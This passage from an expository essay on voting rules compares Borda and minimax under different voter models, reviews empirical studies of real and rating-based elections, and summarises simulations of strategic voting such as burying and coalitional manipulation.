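- how often each pair of rules disagreed, and how many of the disagreements each rule won;
- how often each rule tied, how the researcher broke the ties, and whether a random tie-breaker changes the order;
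- the average utility lost by each rule, on a scale that runs from a random candidate to the best one;
- the same figures for more than one number of candidates and voters.

Darlington's 2016 paper meets part of this standard. For each pair of rules in Studies 2 to 8, it gives the number of trials for each of the nine combinations of success, wrong choice and tie, so readers can calculate minimax's lead with or without ties.

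## Which voter model resembles real elections

Whether Borda or minimax does better in real elections depends on which voter model resembles them, and ranked ballots give some evidence.

### Linked and unlinked choices

Suppose 100 voters rank four candidates, and A beats B and C beats D, each by 60 votes to 40. In a quality model with independent errors, a voter who misjudges A and B is no more likely than anyone else to misjudge C and D, so 60% of the 60 voters who prefer A to B, or 36 voters, should also prefer C to D. In a spatial model with one issue, a voter's position determines both choices, so the choices are linked.

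| Voters who prefer | A and C | A and D | B and C | B and D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality model, independent errors | 36 | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| One issue, A and C both on the left | 60 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| One issue, A on the left and C on the right | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |

With more issues, the link can be weaker. If voters are normally distributed and equally spread on every issue, its strength depends on the angle between the line from B to A and the line from D to C. The link is strongest when the lines are parallel and disappears when they are at right angles, and then the spatial model also gives 36, 24, 24 and 16. A single set of four candidates is therefore weak evidence. With many issues, two random lines are usually close to a right angle, so a spatial model is hard to distinguish from a quality model with this test.

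A link doesn't prove that voters disagree about policy, either. Darlington notes that some voters may care more about honesty than others. Those voters would favour the more honest candidate in both contests, which would link their choices even though everyone values honesty.

### Twelve models, three candidates at a time

Tideman and Plassmann (2012) ran the main test of voter models against real data in *Modeling the Outcomes of Vote-Casting in Actual Elections*. They compared twelve models with two sets of rankings, compiled from actual elections and from surveys. They took three candidates at a time, which leaves only six possible rankings, and checked how well each model described the split of ballots among the six.

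Mattei, Forshee and Goldsmith, in *An Empirical Study of Voting Rules and Manipulation with Large Datasets*, define several models of the kind that Tideman and Plassmann tested. Besides impartial culture and impartial anonymous culture, they include:

| Model | Pattern among the six rankings |
|---|---|
| Dual culture | Each ranking is as likely as its reverse, as when two camps oppose each other |
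| Uniform culture | The two rankings with the same favourite are equally likely, as when voters care only about their first choice |
| Unequal unique probabilities | Each ranking has a fixed probability, the same in every election, after the researcher relabels the candidates so that the most common ranking is always A, B, C |

Only the spatial model fitted well, and it described both sets of data far better than the other models did.

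Some of this advantage could come from flexibility. The six shares must add up to 100%, so five of them can vary freely. A spatial model with three candidates has four adjustable numbers per election, while a quality model with equal errors for every candidate has two, the gaps in quality between the candidates. But a model that fits each election only because it is flexible should not also reproduce how results vary between elections. In a 2011 follow-up, Plassmann and Tideman drew the positions from one fixed distribution, and the simulated results varied in the same way as three sets of real data.

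Some of the eleven models that failed are not quality models, although Darlington treats them all as such. Dual culture, for example, makes each ranking as likely as its reverse. A quality model with independent errors can do this only if the candidates are equally good, and then all six rankings are equally likely. Dual culture is closer to a spatial model with the candidates arranged evenly around the centre. The failure of such models is evidence against the random models in common use, but it is a weaker test of the idea that candidates differ in quality.

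### How the fitted model works

*How frequently do different voting rules encounter voting paradoxes in three-candidate elections?* (Plassmann and Tideman, 2013) describes the fitted model in full. Voters are spread over a plane in a bell-shaped distribution that is the same in every direction. Three lines, each midway between two candidates, meet at a single point and divide the plane into six sectors, one for each ranking of the candidates. The share of the distribution in each sector is the expected share of voters with that ranking.

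The distance from the centre of opinion to the point where the lines meet limits how lopsided a contest can be. In the fitted model, this distance averages about 0.61 standard deviations. At that distance, no candidate can expect to beat another by more than about 73% to 27%.

Real ballots vary more than this model predicts if each voter is an independent draw, so Plassmann and Tideman added extra variation. If p is the expected share of a ranking and n the number of voters, then:

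variance of the ranking's actual share = [p(1 − p) / n] × [(330 + n) / 331].

With 1,000 voters, the share varies as much as it would among 249 independent voters. With a million, it varies as much as it would among 331, and adding more voters hardly changes that number. Earlier derivations assumed that sampling error vanishes in a large electorate, an assumption that favours minimax. If the fitted formula is right, minimax's advantage stops growing once the electorate reaches a few thousand.

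The extra variation also explains why majority cycles still occur in about 0.085% of the fitted model's elections, no matter how many people vote.

### Borda, minimax and Black in the fitted elections

Plassmann and Tideman generated a million three-candidate elections for each of sixteen electorate sizes. They applied fourteen voting rules to them, including Borda, Black and Kemeny, which is equivalent to minimax when there are three candidates. The table gives shares of all elections.

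| Voters | No Condorcet winner | Borda passes over a Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2.79% | 6.17% |
| 101 | 0.48% | 3.88% |
| 1,001 | 0.12% | 2.74% |
| 1,000,001 | 0.09% | 2.57% |

With a million voters, plurality failed to elect the Condorcet winner in 4.5% of elections and instant runoff in only 0.3%. Instant runoff failed much more often in the spatial simulations of Merrill and of Chamberlin and Cohen, which had four or five candidates and were not fitted to real elections.

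Borda fails to elect the Condorcet winner much less often in these fitted elections than in the random models. Plassmann and Tideman quote a rate of 8.9% under impartial anonymous culture with many voters, compared with 2.6% in their fitted model. Merrill reports 9.2% under impartial culture with 25 voters, while the fitted model gives 5.6% with 21 voters. Some critics consider it a serious fault that Borda can reject a candidate whom a majority ranks first. In the fitted model this happened in 2.1% of elections with 11 voters and about once in 2,500 elections with 1,000 voters or more.

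The study counted ties and nine kinds of paradox, and it recommends Black's rule and the Nanson rule, which repeatedly removes candidates with a Borda score at or below the average. This count is a poor way to compare Borda with minimax, because one of the nine paradoxes is failing to elect a Condorcet winner. Condorcet-consistent rules such as minimax never do this, and this paradox accounts for nearly all of Borda's total in large electorates.

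A fairer test is how often each rule elects the best candidate. By that measure, Black's rule tended to do best in Tideman and Plassmann's 2014 study, while Bucklin, plurality and the rule that counts only last places did worst, especially with many voters.

If those elections resembled the ones in the table, its figures put upper bounds on the differences between the leading rules' success rates. Black and minimax differ only when there is no Condorcet winner, so Black's success rate can be at most 2.8 percentage points above minimax's with 11 voters and at most 0.1 points above with a million. Black and Borda differ only when a Condorcet winner exists and Borda doesn't elect it, so their rates can be at most 6.2 points apart with 11 voters and 2.6 with a million.

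Ties probably explain much of Black's advantage in small electorates. With 11 voters, minimax ended in a tie in 2.27% of elections, about four-fifths of all the elections without a Condorcet winner. Black's rule, which uses Borda scores in those elections, tied in only 0.85%. With ten voters the gap was larger, at 20.8% against 6.5%, because an even number of voters can split equally between two candidates.

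### Ratings of films and musicians

Real ranked ballots are scarce, so some researchers build elections from ratings that people gave for another purpose. Mattei and colleagues used about 100 million film ratings from Netflix customers, who had a reason to rate honestly because Netflix based its recommendations on their ratings. They treated films as candidates and counted any three films as an election if at least 350 customers had given each of the three a different rating. This produced about 14 million elections, and a similar search for sets of four films produced another 11 million.

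The common random models fitted these elections poorly. Mattei and colleagues measured the distance between the actual ballot shares of the six rankings and the shares each model predicted. The average distance for impartial culture was about 0.31, the same as if one ranking got 45% of the ballots and the other five got 11% each. The average was 0.28 for dual culture and 0.17 for uniform culture. These two models can be compared fairly because both adjust to each election and have the same number of free values, while impartial culture cannot adjust at all.

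Mattei and colleagues suggest that uniform culture did best because most people rate good films above bad ones. That would make the Netflix elections closer to a quality model than to a contest between political positions. They did not test a spatial model, but they found that fewer than 0.05% of the three-film elections were single-peaked, as a spatial model with one issue would require. This is a strict test, because one customer with an unusual ranking among hundreds can make an election fail it.

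Borda, instant runoff and plurality each elected the Condorcet winner about 95% of the time. The data left out customers who gave two of the films the same rating, which may have raised these rates.

Hansen's *The Random Pairs Voting Rule* used Yahoo ratings of musicians to construct 61,566 elections, each with seven artists and at least 60,000 voters. Only 70 had no Condorcet winner, compared with 35.7% of seven-candidate elections in Merrill's impartial culture simulations. Yet Borda elected the Condorcet winner only 81.5% of the time, slightly below the 85.3% in Merrill's simulations. A dataset can therefore have far fewer paradoxes than impartial culture and still resemble it in how often Borda departs from the Condorcet winner.

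A reviewer suggested that ties may explain the low rate, since nearly 30% of all ratings were zero and another 24% were exactly 90. Hansen broke ties on each ballot at random, which is unlikely to have changed Borda's result much. Each tied artist gets the higher place about half the time, so with 60,000 voters the effect almost cancels out. The overlap between elections is a more serious concern. Each election needed seven of the 500 most-rated artists, all rated by the same 60,000 people, so a few famous artists may appear in thousands of elections.

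The Yahoo ratings also show that the Condorcet winner is not always the candidate with the highest total rating. The artist with the highest total was the Condorcet winner in only 77.4% of the elections that had one. If ratings are taken as utilities, minimax would have elected the best artist in about 77% of those elections. In the German surveys that Green-Armytage and colleagues used, the corresponding figure was above 95%. Hansen's figures don't show whether Borda would have done better on this measure.

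### Paradoxes in real ballots

*Characterizations of voting rules based on majority margins* (2025) counts elections without a Condorcet winner in several collections of ranked ballots, including polls that people ran on the websites Condorcet Internet Voting Service and Stable Voting. The table compares three of these collections with the elections built from ratings.

| Source | Elections | Average voters | Average candidates | No Condorcet winner |
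|---|---|---|---|---|
| American ranked-choice elections | 458 | 74,840 | 6.1 | 0.4% |
| Condorcet Internet Voting Service | 22,477 | 27 | 9.8 | 26.9% |
| Stable Voting | 974 | 9 | 4.8 | 21.0% |
| Netflix films | 11.4 million | about 500 | 4 | about 0.2% |
| Yahoo musicians | 61,566 | 67,610 | 7 | 0.1% |

The polls and the public elections differ mostly in size. Small electorates often have no Condorcet winner in the fitted spatial model too, and many of these cases are ties between two candidates rather than cycles. With ten voters and three candidates, no candidate beat both rivals in 24.6% of the fitted elections, but in 2.8% with eleven voters, when no contest can be tied. The frequent lack of a Condorcet winner in small polls is therefore compatible with a spatial model and does not show that their voters choose at random.

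The two versions of minimax, based on margins and on opposing votes, elected different candidates in 9% of the polls on the Condorcet Internet Voting Service that had no Condorcet winner, or about 2.4% of all its polls.

Rules rarely disagree in public elections, but it does happen. Among the American elections that Todd and Volić collected, 536 had a Condorcet winner, and instant runoff failed to elect that candidate in at least two of them. *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) used 25 American elections from 2008 to 2012, with four to 25 candidates each. It randomly split each election's ballots in half and checked which rules ranked the candidates identically on both halves. At least one rule did so in 21 elections, but it was not always the same rule. This test measures stability, not accuracy, since a rule that always listed the candidates alphabetically would be perfectly stable.

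*Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements* (2026) examined the spread of voters' rankings of each candidate in Glasgow council elections, New South Wales elections and a 2017 French survey. The results did not cluster near impartial culture, and some candidates divided voters into two camps, one ranking them high and the other low. The fitted spatial model excludes two-peaked electorates, but that pattern alone doesn't require one. If one candidate stands slightly left of centre and all the others slightly right of it, voters in a bell-shaped electorate will also rank the left candidate either at the top or at the bottom.

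### What three candidates cannot show

A spatial model without quality can fit three-candidate elections well even if voters care about quality. Suppose voters penalise squared distance and make no errors. A stands at (0, 1), B at (1, 0) and C at (−1, 0), and A has a quality of 1 while B and C have none. Removing A's quality and moving all three candidates down by half a unit, to (0, 0.5), (1, −0.5) and (−1, −0.5), leaves every voter's preferences unchanged, including their strength. For example, a voter at (1, 1) rates A one unit above B and B four units above C in both versions.

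The same trick works for any three candidates on a plane who are not in a straight line, because some shift always has the same effect as their differences in quality. Adding quality to the spatial model therefore cannot improve its fit to three-candidate ballots under these assumptions, even if voters care a great deal about quality. With four candidates and two issues, a shift usually can't reproduce the differences in quality, so ballots with four or more candidates could distinguish the model with quality from the one without it.

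This removes much of the support for Darlington's decision to leave quality out of his simulations, which he based on the good fit of the pure spatial model. For three candidates, though, the results from the fitted model still hold, because both versions imply the same differences in utility and therefore the same best candidate. The equivalence fails if voters penalise plain distance, because quality then changes the shape of the boundaries between groups of voters.

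Elections with three candidates also reveal little about the number of issues. However many issues there are, three points always lie on a plane, and if voters are equally spread in every direction, only the voters' positions along that plane affect how they rank the three candidates. An election with twenty issues can therefore give the same six shares as one with two. With more candidates, the number of issues matters because Borda's systematic error is greatest when there are few issues. Plassmann and Tideman could simulate elections with four candidates but had not found a way to fit the model to real ones, because the calculation involves slices of a three-dimensional bell curve. They say their recommendation of Black's rule needs to be checked with four or more candidates.

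### From ballots to the best candidate

Plassmann and Tideman cite work by Henry and Mourifié that tested the spatial model as an account of voters' behaviour and rejected it. They reply that they don't claim voters actually think in distances, and need the model only to generate realistic ballots. This is a good defence for counting paradoxes, which depend on the ballots alone, but a weaker one for finding the best candidate, which requires an assumption about what voters gain from each winner. *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?* leaves total utility out of its analysis of real elections because the ballots don't contain it.

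Surveys can help because they ask people directly about candidates, parties and issues. In *Spatial and valence models of voting*, Stiers combined surveys from more than 160 elections in 56 countries to study how much ideology and quality affect the vote. The balance varied with the political context. For example, ideology mattered more when voters disliked all the party leaders. A single fitted model may therefore describe the average election well but be wrong about a particular one, and the voting rule that does best could change from one election to the next.

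Committees and juries may be further from the spatial model than public elections are. Their members often share a goal and disagree mainly about the facts, as Condorcet assumed, so we can't assume that Tideman and Plassmann's results apply to them. But a quality model doesn't always favour Borda. *Voting in Hiring Committees* (2018) compared rules that award points for each place, looking for the one most likely to select a candidate of high ability when committee members can misjudge the candidates. It found that Borda is hardly ever the best of these rules and that plurality never is. The best choice depends on how common high ability is and how well members recognise it. Because the paper compared only rules of this kind, it doesn't show whether minimax would do better than Borda on the same committee.

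## Simulations with strategic voters

Most of the simulations so far assume that every voter ranks the candidates honestly. This part of the voter model matters a good deal for Borda. According to Lehtinen (2007), in *The Borda rule is also intended for dishonest men*, Borda answered a critic of his method, "My scheme is intended only for honest men." Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more candidates, a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under every reasonable ranked-ballot rule. But rules differ in how often this happens, how many voters it takes and what goes wrong if the voters miscalculate.

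### Burying a rival

Burying means ranking a strong rival last, below candidates the voter actually likes less. Darlington gives an example with fifteen voters:

| Voters | 6 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top choice | A | B | C | C |
| Middle | B | A | A | B |
| Bottom | C | C | B | A |

A beats B by 8 votes to 7 and C by 11 to 4, so A is the Condorcet winner. The Borda scores are 19 for A, 18 for B and 8 for C. The five voters who rank B, A, C can help B by putting A last.

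Under Borda, each voter who buries A below C moves one point from A to C. One such voter produces a tie between A and B, and two make B the winner. Under minimax, B's worst loss is by one vote, so B wins only if A loses to C by more than one vote. If four voters bury A, C beats A by 8 to 7, and A and B tie. If all five do, A loses to C by three votes and B wins.

The scheme can backfire if some of the six voters who rank A, B, C put B last in return:

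| B's supporters who put A last | A's supporters who put B last | Borda winner | Minimax winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | B | A |
| 5 | 0 | B | B |
| 2 | 2 | A | A |
| 5 | 3 | C | B and C tie |
| 5 | 4 | C | C |

In the last row, both camps get the candidate they like least. The same happens if nobody retaliates but B's supporters have misjudged the electorate and four of A's supporters honestly prefer C to B.

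Extra candidates make burying more powerful under Borda. In another of Darlington's examples, 55% of voters prefer A to B, 45% prefer B to A, and everyone ranks both above four minor candidates. A voter who moves A from second place to last takes four points from A. If 2.7% of the electorate does so, A loses 10.8 points per 100 voters, more than its ten-point lead over B, and B wins. This cannot happen under minimax, because A still beats every rival by at least 55 to 45 even if all of B's supporters put A last.

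If each camp buries the other's candidate and both agree on the best minor candidate, that candidate wins under Borda, with 400 points per 100 voters against 275 for A and 225 for B. This happens even though no voter honestly ranks the winner above third. Minimax still elects A.

### How often a group could change the winner

*Strategic Voting and Nomination* (Green-Armytage, 2013) tested eight rules on elections from a spatial model, impartial culture and the American National Election Studies. An election counted as manipulable if some group of voters could change their ballots, while everyone else voted honestly, and replace the winner with someone they all preferred. The table shows the percentage of manipulable elections for four of the rules.

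| Source of voters | Candidates | Borda | Minimax | Plurality | Instant runoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial, four issues, 99 voters | 3 | 45 | 20 | 21 | 3 |
| Spatial, four issues, 99 voters | 5 | 83 | 41 | 60 | 12 |
| American surveys | 3 | 55 | 28 | 29 | 3 |
| American surveys | 5 | 89 | 51 | 62 | 13 |
| Impartial culture, 9 voters | 3 | 59 | 35 | 39 | 14 |
| Impartial culture, 99 voters | 3 | 99 | 95 | 95 | 16 |

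Borda was never less manipulable than minimax, but it was not always the most manipulable of the eight rules. Coombs was more manipulable in the American surveys, and approval voting and range voting, which elects the candidate with the highest total rating, were about as manipulable as Borda. Impartial culture is of little use for ranking the rules, because its elections are so close that a group of voters can nearly always change the result. With 999 voters, six of the eight rules were manipulable in nearly every election.

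Green-Armytage also tested burying and compromising separately. Compromising means moving an acceptable candidate up the ballot to stop someone worse. It can defeat a Condorcet winner under Borda but not under minimax, where a voter who prefers B to the winner already counts for B in that contest, so moving B higher adds nothing. In spatial elections with three candidates and four issues, compromising alone could change the result in 12% of elections under Borda and 0.3% under minimax.

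Burying alone worked more often under Borda than under minimax in the spatial elections and the surveys, but less often under impartial culture. Under impartial culture with 29 voters and three candidates, it succeeded in 23% of elections under Borda and 40% under minimax. Borda's rate was lower because the test has every voter who prefers B to the winner A put A last. When the candidates are nearly level, about a sixth of the electorate ranks B, A, C. If all of them bury A, C gains an average of a sixth of a point per voter and usually overtakes B. A smaller group would often have succeeded, so the 23% figure understates how often burying can work under Borda.

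In about 95% of the manipulable elections across all eight rules, the voters who preferred the challenger to the winner could elect the challenger simply by all ranking the challenger first and the winner last.

Green-Armytage and colleagues later compared 54 rules and found the same pattern. In the German surveys, 98.0% of elections under instant runoff had a result that no group could change. The share was the same for Condorcet-Hare, which elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the instant-runoff winner otherwise. It was 84.6% for minimax, 76.9% for Black and 62.3% for Borda. They also proved that if a majority acting together can always elect whomever it wants under a rule, changing the rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one never makes it more manipulable. Borda meets this condition, so Black can never be more manipulable than Borda.

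Parties can exploit Borda by running more candidates, even if every voter is honest. Suppose 70 voters prefer A to all of a party's candidates, 30 prefer all of its candidates to A, and all 100 rank those candidates in the same order. A wins by 140 points to 130 if the party runs two candidates, but the party's leading candidate wins by 230 to 210 if it runs three. Green-Armytage found that Borda gave losing candidates more reason to enter a race than any other rule he tested, while minimax gave them very little.

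### How much agreement makes a rule safe

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains part of this with a modified impartial culture in which a share θ of the voters hold one common ranking and the rest rank the candidates at random. Each rule has a threshold for θ. As the electorate grows, some group can almost always change the winner by voting strategically if θ is below the threshold, and almost never if it is above. For plurality with m candidates, the threshold is (m − 2)/(3m − 2). For instant runoff it is zero, so any positive θ makes manipulation almost always impossible in a large enough electorate.

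For minimax, the threshold is 1/7, however many candidates there are. If A and B are the top two candidates in the common ranking, the voters who prefer B to A are half of the random voters, or (1 − θ)/2 of all voters. They can all rank some third candidate above A. Against that candidate, A keeps the votes of the common group and of the third of the random voters who rank A above both, a share of θ + (1 − θ)/3. B's share against A is (1 − θ)/2. The scheme succeeds if A's share is smaller than B's, which happens when θ is below 1/7.

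Under Borda the same voters put B first and A last. Adding up the points shows that they succeed if θ is below (m − 2)/(m + 1).

| Candidates | Instant runoff | Minimax | Plurality | Borda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% | 14% | 14% | 25% |
| 5 | 0% | 14% | 23% | 50% |
| 10 | 0% | 14% | 29% | 73% |

With ten candidates, almost three-quarters of the voters must hold an identical ranking before Borda is safe from coalitional manipulation. Durand extended the model to all the standard ranked-ballot rules in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) and found that minimax has the same threshold as Schulze. Durand then tested the model's predictions on Netflix ratings and on ranked ballots from the American organisation FairVote. The model put most of the rules in the right order in both datasets, but was less accurate for Bucklin and Coombs.

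### From possible to likely

These figures show how often a group of voters could manipulate the result if it knew how everybody else would vote, coordinated fully and nobody tried to counter it. Green-Armytage and colleagues write that how often manipulation would actually happen is a much harder question, although they think it reasonable to expect more of it where it is more often possible, other things being equal.

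Darlington argues that strategic voting would seldom happen under minimax. A scheme needs many participants, so it is likely to become public before election day, which would alienate independent voters and bring out the other side. Last-minute events can invalidate the calculations behind a scheme, and two opposing schemes can elect a candidate neither side wants.

Darlington tested burying in spatial elections with five candidates and 1,000 voters. He kept 100,000 elections that had a Condorcet winner and a main challenger who would have been the Condorcet winner without the first candidate. Every voter who preferred the challenger to the winner then ranked the winner last. Under minimax, the original winner lost 65,861 of these elections, but the challenger won only 32,725 of them, and one of the other three candidates won the rest. The strategic voters' average rating of the winner rose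 in just under half of the elections they changed. Darlington concludes that they have no real incentive to try burying.

Darlington's result is close to Green-Armytage's. In spatial elections with five candidates and four issues, burying by everyone who preferred a challenger succeeded in 29% of elections under minimax. Green-Armytage counts such successes as a weakness of the rule, while Darlington counts the failures as a deterrent. The failures are a weaker deterrent than they seem, because Darlington's strategic voters bury in every election, including those where a poll would have given them reason not to.

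Darlington applied this test to minimax and Condorcet-Hare but not to Borda. Green-Armytage's corresponding figure for Borda is 55%, nearly twice the figure for minimax. Several of Darlington's practical objections, such as publicity and opposing schemes, also apply to Borda. The main difference is that a scheme under Borda often needs far fewer people.

In a committee, a single voter may be able to change the result. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information* (2024), Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit trained more than 100,000 neural networks to cast one strategic ballot in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network knew its own voter's utilities and one other kind of information, such as the first-place totals, the head-to-head margins or who would win if everyone voted honestly. They generated the elections using independent uniform utilities, a spatial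 model with two issues, and the Mallows model.

The networks learned to manipulate Borda easily but did badly against instant runoff, although a voter with full information can exploit instant runoff quite profitably. Over the three voter models, minimax and Split Cycle, a related Condorcet-consistent rule, were the least manipulable of the eight rules. Instant runoff resists manipulation better than minimax when a whole group acts with full information, so limited information reverses the order of these two rules. Minimax is more resistant than Borda in both cases.

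### The winner after strategic voting

A successful scheme can elect a better candidate than honest voting would have. Lehtinen simulated this for Borda with 201 voters and three candidates, using impartial culture for the rankings. Each voter received an imprecise estimate of every candidate's Borda score, as if from a poll, and worked out how likely each candidate was to finish ahead of each other one. A voter buried their second choice if the expected gain exceeded the expected loss by a set amount:

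expected gain = closeness of the race between first and second choice × (utility of first − utility of second)

expected loss = chance that the last choice beats both × utility lost if it does.

The closeness of two candidates is 1 when each is equally likely to finish ahead of the other and 0 when the order is certain. For example, a voter might have utilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 for three candidates. The voter thinks the first choice has a 70% chance of finishing ahead of the second and an 80% chance of finishing ahead of the last, and that the second choice has a 70% chance of finishing ahead of the last. Burying the second choice then has an expected gain of 0.24 and an expected loss of about 0.04, so the voter buries it. A similar rule determined when voters compromised.

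Strategic voting made Borda elect the candidate with the highest total utility more often in nearly all of Lehtinen's settings. Voters who care most about a candidate are the most likely to vote strategically in that candidate's favour, so their ballots reflect how strongly they feel, which honest rankings cannot do. Strategic votes for a widely liked candidate therefore outnumber strategic votes against that candidate. The improvement was largest when some candidates were good second choices for most voters and others were poor ones. It persisted when voters' information was unreliable and when one of the six groups of voters, each sharing a ranking, always voted honestly. In the settings Lehtinen considers most realistic, 10% to 12% of voters cast a strategic ballot.

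Two of Lehtinen's results limit the conclusion. When voters could bury but not compromise, strategic voting helped only if strength of feeling was closely linked to the rankings. Strategic voting also made Borda elect the Condorcet winner less often. Lehtinen dismisses that measure because it ignores strength of feeling, and he is right to do so when comparing total utility. But his voters do not anticipate one another's strategies, so they never respond to the opposing scheme that would elect a candidate nobody wants. He found similar gains under most of the common rules, so he does not present the results as a reason to prefer Borda.

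Ianovski and colleagues found the opposite effect when one voter, usually on a panel of ten, voted strategically knowing all the other ballots. Manipulation nearly always lowered the quality of the winner, measured by the places voters gave it. The drop was noticeable under Borda, but much smaller than under rules that penalise low places heavily. Borda remained the best of the fifteen points rules on its own measure under impartial culture with fewer than 25 candidates, and in spatial elections with one or two issues and fewer than twelve candidates. In the Mallows model, a rule that gives more weight to the top places did better. On panels modelled on figure-skating judges, one manipulator could affect Borda's result with up to about 50 voters.

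The two studies conflict because they modelled strategic voting and measured welfare differently. Lehtinen simulated many strategic voters, whose strategies partly cancelled out, while Ianovski and colleagues simulated one manipulator whom nobody opposed. Ianovski and colleagues also measured welfare from rankings, which don't record how strongly voters prefer one candidate to another, so they could not detect gains that depend on the strength of those preferences.

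Ianovski and colleagues summarise work by Lu and others, who simulated groups of voters manipulating Borda elections, using ballots modelled on an election in Dublin West. The groups often had a high chance of success, but they never reduced the honest voters' welfare by more than 5%, because the easiest candidates to elect were those who already had broad support. Bassi ran laboratory elections in which five people chose among four candidates, and plurality produced higher total payoffs than Borda.

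### Whether strategy reverses the order

None of these studies measured the quality of the winner under both Borda and minimax with strategic voters, though the German surveys allow a rough estimate. With honest voters, Borda led minimax by 0.23 percentage points in these surveys, but the share of elections that could be manipulated was 22.4 points higher under Borda. Suppose groups of voters use the same share of their opportunities to manipulate under both rules and do the same damage each time. Borda's lead then disappears once strategy replaces the best candidate with a worse one in about one opportunity in a hundred, after subtracting the cases in which it improves the choice. If strategic voting helps on balance, as in Lehtinen's simulations, the lead grows.

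Borda's small lead in the surveys is therefore fragile if organised groups have good information. In spatial elections with one or two issues, minimax is already ahead with honest voters, and coordinated burying should widen its lead. Strategic voting threatens Borda less when voters act separately on rough information, because in Lehtinen's simulations it then usually raised total utility. It can still lower total utility, for example when voters only bury rivals and their strength of feeling is not closely linked to their rankings.

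Borda's larger leads come from models in which voters share a goal but misjudge the candidates. These voters have less reason to bury a rival, since they all want the best candidate to win. A judge who is overconfident in their own ranking or favours a compatriot may still do so, and on a small panel one such judge can be enough to erase Borda's advantage.
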